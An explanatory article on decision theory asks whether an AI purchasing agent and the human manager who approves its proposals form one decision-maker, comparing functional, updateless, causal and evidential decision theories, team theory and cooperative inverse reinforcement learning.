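# Can an AI agent and its human approver be treated as one decision-maker with one decision theory?

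## What is being asked, and the decision theories involved

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. Organisations that use such agents often have a person approve or reject the actions the AI proposes before they are carried out, so what the organisation does depends on both the AI and the approver. The question is whether the two together count as one decision-maker with one decision theory, or as two decision-makers whose separate choices combine to produce a single result.

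The question arises most clearly for two fairly recent theories, functional decision theory and updateless decision theory, which identify a decision-maker with the algorithm it runs. An algorithm can have parts, and nothing obvious requires them all to run in one head or on one computer. A procedure that runs partly in a data centre and partly in a manager's mind therefore looks like a candidate for a single decision-maker. But decision theorists have written little about this arrangement. Their definitions are for single agents, and applying those definitions to a pair needs separate justification.

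### A purchasing agent and its manager

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy office furniture. The agent collects quotes and drafts a contract, but it cannot sign. A manager approves or rejects every contract, and if the manager rejects it, the company's existing supply contract renews. One week, supplier A quotes $90,000 for an order of chairs and supplier B quotes $84,000 for the same order. Renewal would cost $95,000. The agent proposes the contract with B. The manager remembers that B once delivered two months late, which is not in the agent's records, and rejects the contract, so the company pays $95,000 for the renewal.

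Four terms describe this arrangement. The *proposal rule* is the function from the AI's information to the action it proposes. The *approval rule* is the function from the human's information and the proposal to "approve" or "reject". The *fallback* is what happens after a rejection, here the renewal. Joining the three gives the *pair function*, which takes both parties' information as input and has the final action as output. With x for the AI's information, y for the human's, p for the proposal rule, q for the approval rule and d for the fallback, the pair function F is:

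F(x, y) = p(x) if q(y, p(x)) = approve, and d otherwise.

The chair example shows why the fallback and the order of moves matter. The manager might have approved supplier A, which was $5,000 cheaper than renewal, but nobody proposed it. If the fallback had been no chairs at all, the manager might have settled for supplier B.

The pair function also does not determine what the AI and the manager each do. Suppose that at two companies the manager has no information that the AI lacks. At the first, a careful AI proposes the cheapest quote if it comes from a reliable supplier and otherwise proposes renewal, and the manager signs everything. At the second, a careless AI always proposes the cheapest quote, and a strict manager rejects it whenever the supplier is unreliable. The two companies sign the same contracts in all circumstances, so they have the same pair function, even though the AI screens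 out unreliable suppliers at the first company and the manager does so at the second.

The model leaves out a good deal. For example, real managers send drafts back with comments, and an AI may learn from past rejections what its manager will accept. But the main difficulties arise even in a single round of proposal and approval.

### Decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind an agent's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent as an entity, "usually an individual person", capable of deliberation and action, which does not rule out a pair. The orthodox rule is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability if the agent performs that act, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total.

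Most of the difficulty is in how to interpret the "if". *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the main theories as using the same formula but interpreting that word differently. The standard test for these theories is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and may take either box B alone or both. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before leaving, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind.

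An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act it would most like to learn it had done. It calculates the expected value of each act using probabilities conditional on that act. Given that the agent takes only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Given that it takes both boxes, box B is 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

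Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, so the agent's choice cannot affect its contents. Let p be the probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so an agent following CDT takes both boxes. The predictor typically predicts this and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that the better choice in a rigged situation can still leave the agent poorer.

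An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best results, counting the effects everywhere that function is computed or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other, because both compute the same sum. They use the term subjunctive dependence for this kind of match, which occurs because both systems compute, or model, the same function. An agent who supposes that her decision function outputs "two boxes" must therefore also suppose that the predictor foresaw it. On that basis one box is worth $990,000 and two boxes $11,000, so a follower of FDT takes one. This reasoning relies on logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions that a fixed computation had a different output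 from its real one. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), nobody has yet given these a proper mathematical definition.

EDT and FDT give the same figures here, but they differ in a blackmail case from *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017). An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. A follower of EDT pays, because anyone who gets the letter and pays has no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because neither the payment nor the output of the agent's decision function affects whether there are termites.

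Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy (a map from observations to actions) that is best by its prior beliefs, then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it observes. The theory goes back to Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats the agent as a program that receives an input string and must choose an output string. In one of Dai's examples, an agent has $100 and a coin is tossed. On heads, someone asks for the $100. On tails, a predictor pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. With a fair coin and a perfect predictor, paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average, and refusing leaves $100. A follower of UDT hands over the money even after seeing heads. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse at that point, although, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, they would have agreed to pay if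 asked beforehand.

Dai later changed the theory in a way that bears on pairs. The original version chose each action separately, so an agent using it could fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose a UDT agent sees one side of a coin and must choose between $10 and $20, while a simulation determines what it would have chosen on seeing the other side. If the two choices differ, it gets nothing. Under the original version, the agent might choose $10 whichever side it sees, because it expects its counterpart to do the same. In the revised version, as formulated in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011), the agent scores every possible map from inputs to outputs, selects the best one, and only then looks up its input. It therefore always takes the $20. The pair function is also a map from inputs to actions, so one can ask which pair function would be best, just as one asks which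 policy would be best for a single agent. It is less clear whether anyone in the pair is in a position to choose it.

FDT and UDT are closely related. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's UDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that ranges over policies. In Newcomb's problem, choosing a policy gives the same result as choosing an act.

Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of 1,071 philosophers favoured taking one box and 39% favoured taking two. Among 48 decision theorists, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) sides with CDT and with taking two boxes in any version of the problem that could happen with present technology. Neal thinks a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation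 is conscious, participants cannot tell whether they are the real person or the simulation, and then even CDT favours one box. Taking one box therefore does not by itself show that an agent rejects CDT.

### Three senses of "the pair has a decision theory"

The claim that the pair has some decision theory T could be about what the pair does, how it decides what to do, or how others ought to judge it.

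In the *behavioural* sense, T describes the pair's behaviour, meaning that T would recommend the pair's final actions under some assignment of probabilities and utilities. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, discusses the general practice of inferring people's beliefs and desires from their choices. The description can still hold despite occasional lapses, because the interpreter can fit the closest consistent set of preferences and treat the choices that don't fit as mistakes.

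The behavioural sense is easier for a purchasing pair to satisfy than it may seem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT, EDT and FDT all agree whenever an act is correlated only with things it causes. Ordinary furniture buying is mostly like that, so years of contracts might fit all three theories equally well. Separating them would require cases with predictors, such as a supplier who sets prices by forecasting what this AI and this manager will accept. Buchak raises another worry. If the pair prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, an interpreter can still treat it as consistent by counting "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different goods. With enough freedom of that kind, an interpreter can make any behaviour fit the theory, and attributing the theory to the pair becomes uninformative. A behavioural claim therefore needs some limit on how finely the interpreter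 may divide the options.

In the *computational* sense, something inside the pair calculates the quantity T uses to rank the options and selects the option with the highest value. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, draws a related contrast between treating an agent's probabilities and utilities as psychologically real and treating them as a mere representation of its preferences. The behavioural and computational senses can easily diverge. Suppose the pair faces Newcomb's problem. The AI proposes taking one box because most of the worked examples in its training data ended that way, and the manager approves because the proposal costs nothing. The pair has behaved as a follower of FDT would, but neither half has compared the expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000. Or the AI might carry out the CDT calculation correctly for every purchase while the manager rejects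 anything above a spending cap. The AI then computes CDT, but it would be a stretch to credit the calculation to the pair, because the cap often determines the pair's final action.

The distinction matters especially for FDT, because the theory depends heavily on what counts as the algorithm. Kocurek remarks in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT's proponents explain this notion only briefly. Kocurek models a decision algorithm as a mathematical function and sets aside a finer notion, on which different algorithms can have all the same inputs and outputs. On the finer notion, the two furniture companies with the same pair function would have different algorithms.

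Tests of AI models do not settle the computational question either. The research group Epoch AI publishes results from DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing. A model's answers are better evidence of what it recommends when asked than of how an agent built on it selects contracts, and the test does not cover the manager.

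In the *normative* sense, T is the standard by which one should judge the pair's choices, whether or not the pair meets it or anything inside the pair computes it. Buchak distinguishes using such a standard to guide one's own actions from using it to assess someone else's. Assessment extends to a pair fairly easily, since an auditor can go through the company's contracts and check whether each was the one T recommends. Guidance is harder to extend because the AI controls only the proposal and the manager only the approval, so neither can simply follow the advice "make this the final action". Such advice may apply more naturally to whoever designs the procedure by choosing the AI, instructing the manager and setting the fallback. Both the auditor and the designer also need one set of probabilities and one set of values to apply expected utility, but the AI, the manager and the company may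 each have their own.

### Three views and four disputes

One view is that the pair is a single algorithm that computes the pair function, and that FDT or UDT applies to it as to any other agent. Another view, the closest to ordinary game theory, is that the AI and the human are two agents, each with its own decision theory, and that the final action is the outcome of a game between them. A third view is that the pair is a group agent, a collective that has its own beliefs and goals and acts on them coherently enough to count as an agent. Some philosophers believe that companies and committees are agents of this kind.

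Supporters of these views disagree about what it means to suppose that the pair had chosen otherwise, since the change could be in the proposal, the approval or the pair function as a whole. They also disagree about what follows when the AI and the human use different decision theories, and about whether a right of veto leaves the pair with consistent preferences or with preferences that have gaps or change depending on what the AI proposes. If the AI and the human differ in both beliefs and goals, it is doubtful that any single set of beliefs and goals can represent them both.

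## The view that the pair is one algorithm with one decision theory

FDT and UDT identify an agent with its algorithm, and they apply to functions. The pair implements a function, so a supporter of either theory has a simple reason to treat the pair as one agent.

This argument is stronger than it first appears, because the function that the pair computes sometimes explains something that neither the agent nor the approver explains alone. But FDT and UDT describe agents that do more than compute a function from inputs to actions, and most pairs don't do those additional things.

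### Two companies with the same pair function

The two calculators that illustrate subjunctive dependence only need to compute the same sum. They can differ in design, and Yudkowsky and Soares imagine them on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens might have discovered arithmetic independently.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies the answer from a calculator in Paris would write something different if the calculator showed something different. Things that match only by coincidence do not subjunctively depend on each other. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink even if the one in Paris were green.

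Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to a prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin, in separate rooms, each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A follower of CDT defects, because her choice does not affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more either way. A follower of FDT cooperates, because she expects $1,000,000 if the reasoning she shares with her twin leads to cooperating and only $1,000 if it leads to defecting.

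Suppose the two furniture companies with the same pair function are in the twins' place. At one, the careful AI proposes cooperating and its manager signs. At the other, the careless AI proposes defecting, the strict manager rejects the proposal, and the fallback is to cooperate. The AIs make different proposals and the managers give different verdicts, but the companies take the same final action, as they would on any other occasion. Someone who compared only the AIs, or only the managers, would miss that the companies act alike.

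This is probably the best argument for treating the pair as one algorithm. By Yudkowsky and Soares' definition, the behaviour of both companies depends subjunctively on a single function, which is neither the proposal rule nor the approval rule. However, a follower of FDT cooperates with her twin because she reasons from such a dependence, and it does not follow that anyone at either company does so.

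### The agent in FDT's formula

Yudkowsky and Soares give a formula for what an FDT agent chooses. With a variable renamed for readability, it is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a in A that maximises E(V | do(N = a)).

The terms have these meanings:

- P is the agent's probability distribution. It covers ordinary events and also the values of mathematical functions, such as 6288 + 1048.
- G is a graph of what depends on what. Its arrows represent logical dependence as well as causal dependence.
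- x is what the agent has observed.
- A is the set of available actions.
- V is the value of the outcome, and E(V | ...) is its expected value under the supposition that follows the bar.
- N is the variable in the agent's own model that stands for the output of FDT(P, G, x), the very calculation the agent is carrying out.
- do(N = a) is an operation that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent sets N to a, recalculates everything downstream of N in the graph, and leaves the rest alone.

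The formula refers to itself, since N stands for the result of a calculation that uses N. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless because the agent needs a variable for the result but does not need to know the result in advance.

The corresponding formula for CDT has the agent's physical act in place of FDT's N. In the twin dilemma, the twin's choice is downstream of N but not of the agent's physical act. A follower of FDT therefore treats the twin's choice as changing with her own, while a follower of CDT holds it fixed.

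The two theories also handle observations differently. A CDT agent updates her probabilities on what she sees, while an FDT agent changes which variable she intervenes on, because there is a separate N for each possible observation. The difference matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in box B only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. A CDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes. An FDT agent intervenes on her output for the observation "both full", and she leaves box A behind because the predictor's decision to fill box B depends on that output.

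Someone has to supply the graph G. Pearl showed how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no equivalent method for logical dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### Dai's question about a program

Dai reaches a similar theory from a programmer's starting point. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the AI has access to its own source code S, and its input X contains all its memories and sensory data. Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y instead of Z on input X.

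The immediate consequence, which Dai calls computational, is that any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y. The choice of Y also has logical consequences, which reach programs that never call S. For example, it affects a program that calls a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output. Dai then treats the physical universe as a program with S embedded in it. To make a decision, the AI looks for every place where the world program calls S on input X and chooses the output that makes the program run in the way the AI most prefers.

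The proposal leaves two large problems open. One is how to be uncertain about mathematics, for which Dai inserts a placeholder called a "mathematical intuition". The other is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about a program. In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition M gives the probability M(X, Y, E) that the world programs would run in the way E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. With U(E) for the utility of E, the expected utility of returning Y is:

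EU(Y, given X) = the sum over all E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

This is the original theory, UDT1. In another of Dai's examples of its failure to coordinate with itself, an agent has just learned that it is one of two copies, numbered 1 and 2. Each copy knows its number and must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option. Copy 1 can consider what would follow if S returned A on input 1, but that supposition does not determine what S returns on input 2. The options are otherwise alike, so neither copy has a reason to prefer A. If both break the tie by picking A, they get nothing.

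The revised theory, UDT1.1, scores whole maps instead. For a map f:

EU(f) = the sum over all E of M(f, E) × U(E).

The copies' problem has four such maps. Two assign the same option to both numbers and earn nothing, while the other two assign different options and each earn the copies $20 in total. The two better maps tie, but both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, follow the same map, and choose different options.

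Dai's copies are the closest thing in this literature to an AI with an approver. The roles of proposer and approver take the place of the numbers 1 and 2. If the AI and the manager both ran the same UDT1.1 program, with the same mathematical intuition and the same utilities, each would calculate the best combination of a proposal rule and an approval rule and carry out its own part. The pair would count as one UDT agent in a strong sense, because the same calculation, carried out twice, would select both rules.

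The best proposal rule depends on the approval rule, so it makes sense to choose the two together by scoring complete pair functions rather than proposals in isolation. Suppose supplier B has a 30% chance of being unreliable, an unreliable supplier costs the company an extra $25,000, and only the manager can tell whether B is reliable. As before, B's price is $84,000, A's is $90,000, and renewal, which follows a rejection, costs $95,000. If the manager signs everything, proposing B costs $91,500 on average, so the AI does better to propose A. If the manager rejects B whenever it is unreliable, proposing B costs an average of 0.7 × $84,000 plus 0.3 × $95,000, or $87,300, so the AI does better to propose B.

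### From a joint function to a joint agent

Yudkowsky, Soares and Dai's definitions of FDT and UDT suggest an argument for this view, though the three do not discuss an AI and its approver as a pair. Both theories evaluate the outputs of functions regardless of what implements them, so they apply to the pair function as they would to any other agent's decision function.

The agent and manager can be joined into one algorithm without difficulty, even if, for example, the manager is stricter when tired, because the manager's information y can include tiredness. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for any remaining randomness. Subjunctive dependence between an agent and a predictor weakens if the agent is partly random, but it does not disappear.

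The weak point of this view is the step from computing a function to being an agent with a decision theory. A calculator and the scribe who copies its answers also compute a function together, but it would be odd to say that they have a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares use "decision function" more narrowly, for a collection of rules and methods that takes a set of beliefs and goals and selects an action. The function the pair computes takes information and returns an action, but there may be no single set of beliefs and goals behind it.

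FDT's formula contains one distribution P, one graph G and one measure of value V, but the AI and the manager each have their own. In the chair example, only the manager knew about supplier B's late delivery. The formula gives no recommendation for the pair until someone specifies whose model to use or how to combine the two. It also requires N to stand for the output of a calculation the agent actually carries out. If the AI picks the cheapest quote and the manager works through a checklist, nothing in the pair carries out a calculation of that form.

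An outside auditor with a model of the market could get around this by putting the pair function's output in place of N, working out which final action would have been best, and judging the pair by that standard. But even a pair that always took the best action would have FDT as its theory only in the behavioural sense, not the computational one.

Even if the AI and the manager both use FDT, there are two calculations, each with its own N. With identical models, they would still have different observations and so intervene on different variables. The formula does not merge these into a single choice. Dai's revised theory, UDT1.1, does better here because the AI and the manager could both derive their parts from one policy, but only if they share the same program, probabilities and utilities. No human manager runs UDT1.1, and a company that gave the manager the AI's probabilities would lose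 whatever the manager knew that the AI did not.

The pair would come closer to being a single FDT agent if the manager told the AI everything relevant in advance, the AI applied the formula to the combined information, and the manager approved any proposal that followed from the calculation. One FDT calculation would then determine the final action, and checking it would be a step in the same procedure. But the manager would no longer exercise independent judgement, which is usually the reason for having an approver.

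The pair function also leaves out how long a decision takes. Dai noticed a similar gap in UDT. In an email from April 2010, later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai describes a predictor who simulates an agent for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation reaches that answer in time, so an agent that reaches the right answer too slowly does badly. In Dai's tentative solution, UDT2, the agent chooses both a program to turn itself into and how long to deliberate before doing so. Dai has since expressed dissatisfaction with this version. Delay can also matter for the purchasing pair. If a quote expires after a day, a company whose manager signs within the hour gets the contract and one whose manager takes three days loses it, even if both managers would approve exactly the same proposals.

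### Whether any fact settles which algorithm a pair runs

The argument so far assumes there is a fact about which function a pair computes. The philosopher William MacAskill denies this. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign has its usual meaning in the foreign country, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then negates the answer. But if a minus sign marks a positive number there, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and whether they run the same algorithm depends on how one interprets their outputs. If so, whether a predictor runs the same algorithm as an agent is also a matter of interpretation, and FDT gives no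 determinate advice.

The calculators themselves may not be a serious problem for FDT. Anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows, whatever the minus sign means. Dai's logical consequences already include subroutines whose output can be derived from S's output even when the two outputs differ. We can recognize this kind of dependence without deciding whether the algorithms are identical.

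MacAskill raises a harder case for FDT. Most accounts of physical computation count a process as running an algorithm if some mapping connects its physical states to the algorithm's steps. Such mappings are easy to find, so on these accounts very many processes run very many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match an agent's algorithm under one of these mappings, then supposing a different output for the agent would mean supposing a different economy, which is irrelevant to the agent's choice. FDT therefore needs a way to exclude unwanted matches. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that fully specifying the theory will require a non-trivial account of algorithmic similarity.

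Abram Demski, a researcher who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, replied that the problems behind this indeterminacy affect other decision theories as well. Demski also suggested that logical counterfactuals could be subjective, as probabilities are for Bayesians, who treat them as degrees of belief. Two people can assign different probabilities to rain without either being wrong about an objective fact, and each can still use their own to decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, an agent might have its own view of what depends on its decision. Demski did not think that this removed the difficulty, and agreed that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

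The reply is reasonably good for a single agent, but it works less well for a pair. A subjective dependence, like a subjective probability, would have to be part of somebody's view. The AI might believe that a supplier's price depends on what the AI proposes, while the manager believes that it depends on what the manager will sign. Each could be right by their own model. Saying that the pair has a view of what depends on its decision would require a way to combine these two views, and that is much of what the single-algorithm view was meant to establish.

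MacAskill's alternative avoids the question of which algorithm is running. It uses a single decision theory, such as CDT, to evaluate acts, characters, rules or anything else. The best rule to adopt may then sometimes require an act that is not itself the best one. In purchasing, a company could compare pair functions by their expected causal consequences, including how suppliers would respond to them, and install the best one without deciding whether the resulting pair is an agent. This would preserve much of the practical appeal of the single-algorithm view without FDT.

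### Where the pair ends

Even if someone could say which function a given set of parts computes, it would still be unclear which parts to include. The manager's company sets a spending cap, the manager may also use a credit-rating service, and the AI relies on a search engine and a database of suppliers. All of these affect the final contract, and one can join each of them to the pair function just as one joins the approval rule to the proposal rule. There is therefore no mathematical reason to stop at the approver. There isn't always a reason to include the approver either, because if the manager signs everything, the pair function is the same as the proposal rule.

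Dai's theory avoids this problem by stipulating that the AI has source code S and that everything else belongs to the world program. A pair has no equivalent document that lists its parts.

Which algorithm is relevant depends on how the predictor makes its forecast, so it may be the AI's in one negotiation and the pair's in the next. If a supplier forecasts the company's decisions by running a copy of the same AI model, the forecast depends on the proposal rule. If the supplier uses the manager's checklist, the forecast depends on the approval rule, and if the supplier simulates the whole purchasing process, it depends on the pair function. A supplier who uses the industry average models none of these. MacAskill makes a similar point about a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor does not run the agent's algorithm or anything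 like it, and MacAskill argues that FDT would then most naturally give the same advice as CDT.

We can use a formal definition of agency to draw boundaries without starting from a predictor. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. This example should encourage supporters of the single-algorithm view, since a firm can count as one agent even though it usually contains many people.

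To apply the definition, Kenton and colleagues use causal graphs with an extra variable for the mechanism behind each ordinary variable. In their example, a mouse on an icy surface chooses to go left or right and ends up where it intended 75% of the time. There is a 90% chance that cheese is on the right. If an experimenter cuts this chance to 10% and the mouse can learn about the change, its decision rule changes. From this response, they identify the mouse's movement as a decision and the cheese as part of its objective.

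The same kind of experiment can be run on the purchasing pair. Suppose the price of renewal falls from $95,000 to $80,000, and both the AI and the manager find out. If the graph includes only the final action, and that action switches to renewal, the pair looks like one agent. If the graph shows the proposal and the approval separately, the experimenter can check what each responds to. The AI's proposals might change with prices but not with delivery times, while the manager's approvals change with both. That would suggest two decisions with different objectives, and so two agents. If the manager would sign any proposal at any price, the signature would not count as a decision. Whether the pair counts as one agent therefore depends partly on which variables the experimenter chose to measure.

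The definition can also extend the boundary beyond the pair. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat will not adapt, so on its own it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. An AI with fixed rules and a manager with a fixed checklist may be like the thermostat. If the company would rewrite the checklist when circumstances changed, the agent includes the company.

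*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes a different approach, in which a system's history is irrelevant. In this paper's account, a system counts as an agent if it can be consistently interpreted as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting in a world whose state one cannot fully observe. The interpretation does not have to match the system's real environment, and it can include actions even if the system is a machine with no outputs. An analyst could treat the AI and the manager as one machine and look for a POMDP that it solves. This could reveal whether a proposed boundary encloses an agent, but the analyst would have to propose the boundary first.

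*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) makes explicit the choice of where to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment. It represents the agent as a set of options, the environment as a set of possible conditions, and the world as a table with a result for each combination. For the purchasing pair, one table could treat the AI as the agent and the manager as part of its environment, with a row for each proposal rule and a column for each combination of approval rule and market conditions. A second table could treat the pair as the agent, with a row for each combination of proposal rule and approval rule. Both tables describe the same purchases, but the second treats every combination of rules as an available option. A company that configures the AI and instructs the manager may have all those options, but the AI and the manager each control only one of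 the two rules.

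## The view that the pair is two agents playing a game

In the chair example, the company paid for renewal even though supplier A's quote was $5,000 lower. If the pair is one decision-maker, it chose the more expensive option. But neither the AI nor the manager preferred renewal to A. The AI's goal was the lowest price, and the manager objected only to B.

Supporters of the two-agent view don't find this puzzling, because they think only the AI and the manager make decisions. The AI chooses a proposal, taking the manager's likely response as given, and the manager chooses a verdict, taking the proposal as given. "The pair's choice" is a name for the outcome of their game, just as the length of a queue results from many people's decisions to join it, though nobody decides how long it will be.

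This is the orthodox position. As Gold and Sugden note in *Theories of Team Agency* (2007), decision theorists almost universally assume that agency belongs to individuals. The view also avoids the main problem with the single-algorithm view, because its supporters don't need to find one set of beliefs and goals behind the pair function. It allows the AI and the manager to have conflicting goals, though the pair's choices may then fit no consistent ranking. The view is hardest to defend when the two want exactly the same thing, since it is then less clear what one gains by counting two agents.

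### Proposal and response

Game theorists would model a single purchase as a sequential game. The AI moves first and the manager second, and each gets a payoff that depends on the final action. Game theorists usually solve such a game by backward induction. They first work out the manager's best verdict on each possible proposal, and then the AI's best proposal given those verdicts.

Suppose, as before, that both care only about the company's costs and that an unreliable supplier adds $25,000. A manager who knows that B is unreliable rejects it, because B would cost $109,000 and renewal would cost $95,000. The same manager would sign with A at $90,000, so an AI that knew all this would propose A. An AI that knows only that B has a 30% chance of being unreliable still does better on average by proposing B, even though the manager will sometimes renew instead. This explains the $95,000 as a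 bad result of a sensible proposal, without attributing any preferences to the pair.

Backward induction also limits which approval rules the AI has reason to expect the manager to follow. A manager might threaten to reject anything above $85,000, hoping the AI will bargain harder. If the AI proposes A anyway, carrying out the threat costs the company $5,000. A manager who decides each case by its consequences will sign, so an AI that foresees this can ignore the threat.

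FDT does not by itself count against the two-agent view. An AI may follow FDT while its manager neither runs nor models the AI's algorithm. In the AI's graph, N, the output of the AI's calculation, has an arrow to the proposal. The proposal and the manager's information both have arrows to the manager's verdict, and the manager's information does not depend on N. When the AI supposes a different output, it holds the manager's information and approval rule fixed and changes the verdict only if the manager would respond differently to the new proposal. N then affects everything else only through the proposal, so FDT and CDT recommend the same act.

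The graph changes if the manager predicts the AI, for example by running a copy of it on this month's quotes before writing this month's checklist. The checklist then depends on N by a route that bypasses the proposal. An AI that follows FDT takes this dependence into account, while one that follows CDT holds the checklist fixed. But the manager would then be related to the AI as the predictor is to the player in Newcomb's problem, and few people would be tempted to call those two a single agent. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a unified account of decision theory and game theory, so its supporters can accept that the AI and the manager are separate players.

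### Teams and a planner with divided information

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory to study people who share a goal but have different information. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. He places team theory between individual decision theory and game theory. The AI and the manager are a team in this sense if both want to minimise the company's costs and both start from the same probabilities, even though only the AI has read the quotes and only the manager remembers the late delivery.

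*Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (Detwarasiti and Shachter, 2005) presents two standard descriptions of a team, as a game in which all players have identical payoffs and as one individual with imperfect recall. On the second description, the purchasing pair is a single forgetful buyer, who did not remember B's late delivery when drafting the contract and no longer remembers the other quotes when signing it. The actions, information and payoffs are the same on both descriptions, but what counts as a solution differs. A single buyer looks for the best combination of rules, while the standard solution to a game is a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player can do better by changing only their own rule.

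*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies similar ideas to AI. In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible function and learns more by watching the human act. The paper proves that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with a single actor, called a coordinator. The coordinator sees what both players see, but doesn't know the reward function. It gives each player a rule for turning private information into actions.

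In the purchasing case, a coordinator would give the agent a proposal rule and the human an approval rule. This coordinator exists only in the calculation, though it closely resembles the single decision-maker that supporters of the single-algorithm view want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that computing the best pair of policies "is not the same as 'solving'" the game, because a real robot must also cope with coordination problems and with uncertainty about what the human will do. The best pair shows what the two could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned the reward.

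Their example of making office supplies shows what the human and the robot have to coordinate. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ. Suppose that θ is 0.52 and that the robot initially thinks all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expected this behaviour would infer that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot infers that θ is near 0.5, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.04 on the first step and gains 3.2 on the second.

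The signal works only if the robot reads it as the human intends. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games, which include CIRL, that what the robot should believe after an action depends on the human's whole policy. Making one of each shows that the human is nearly indifferent only if they would have made two of a kind when one kind was clearly better. Similarly, a manager might reject a barely acceptable contract to teach the AI how much late deliveries matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this incentive to teach as their reason for modelling the human as an actor, whereas some earlier researchers had treated the human as part of the environment.

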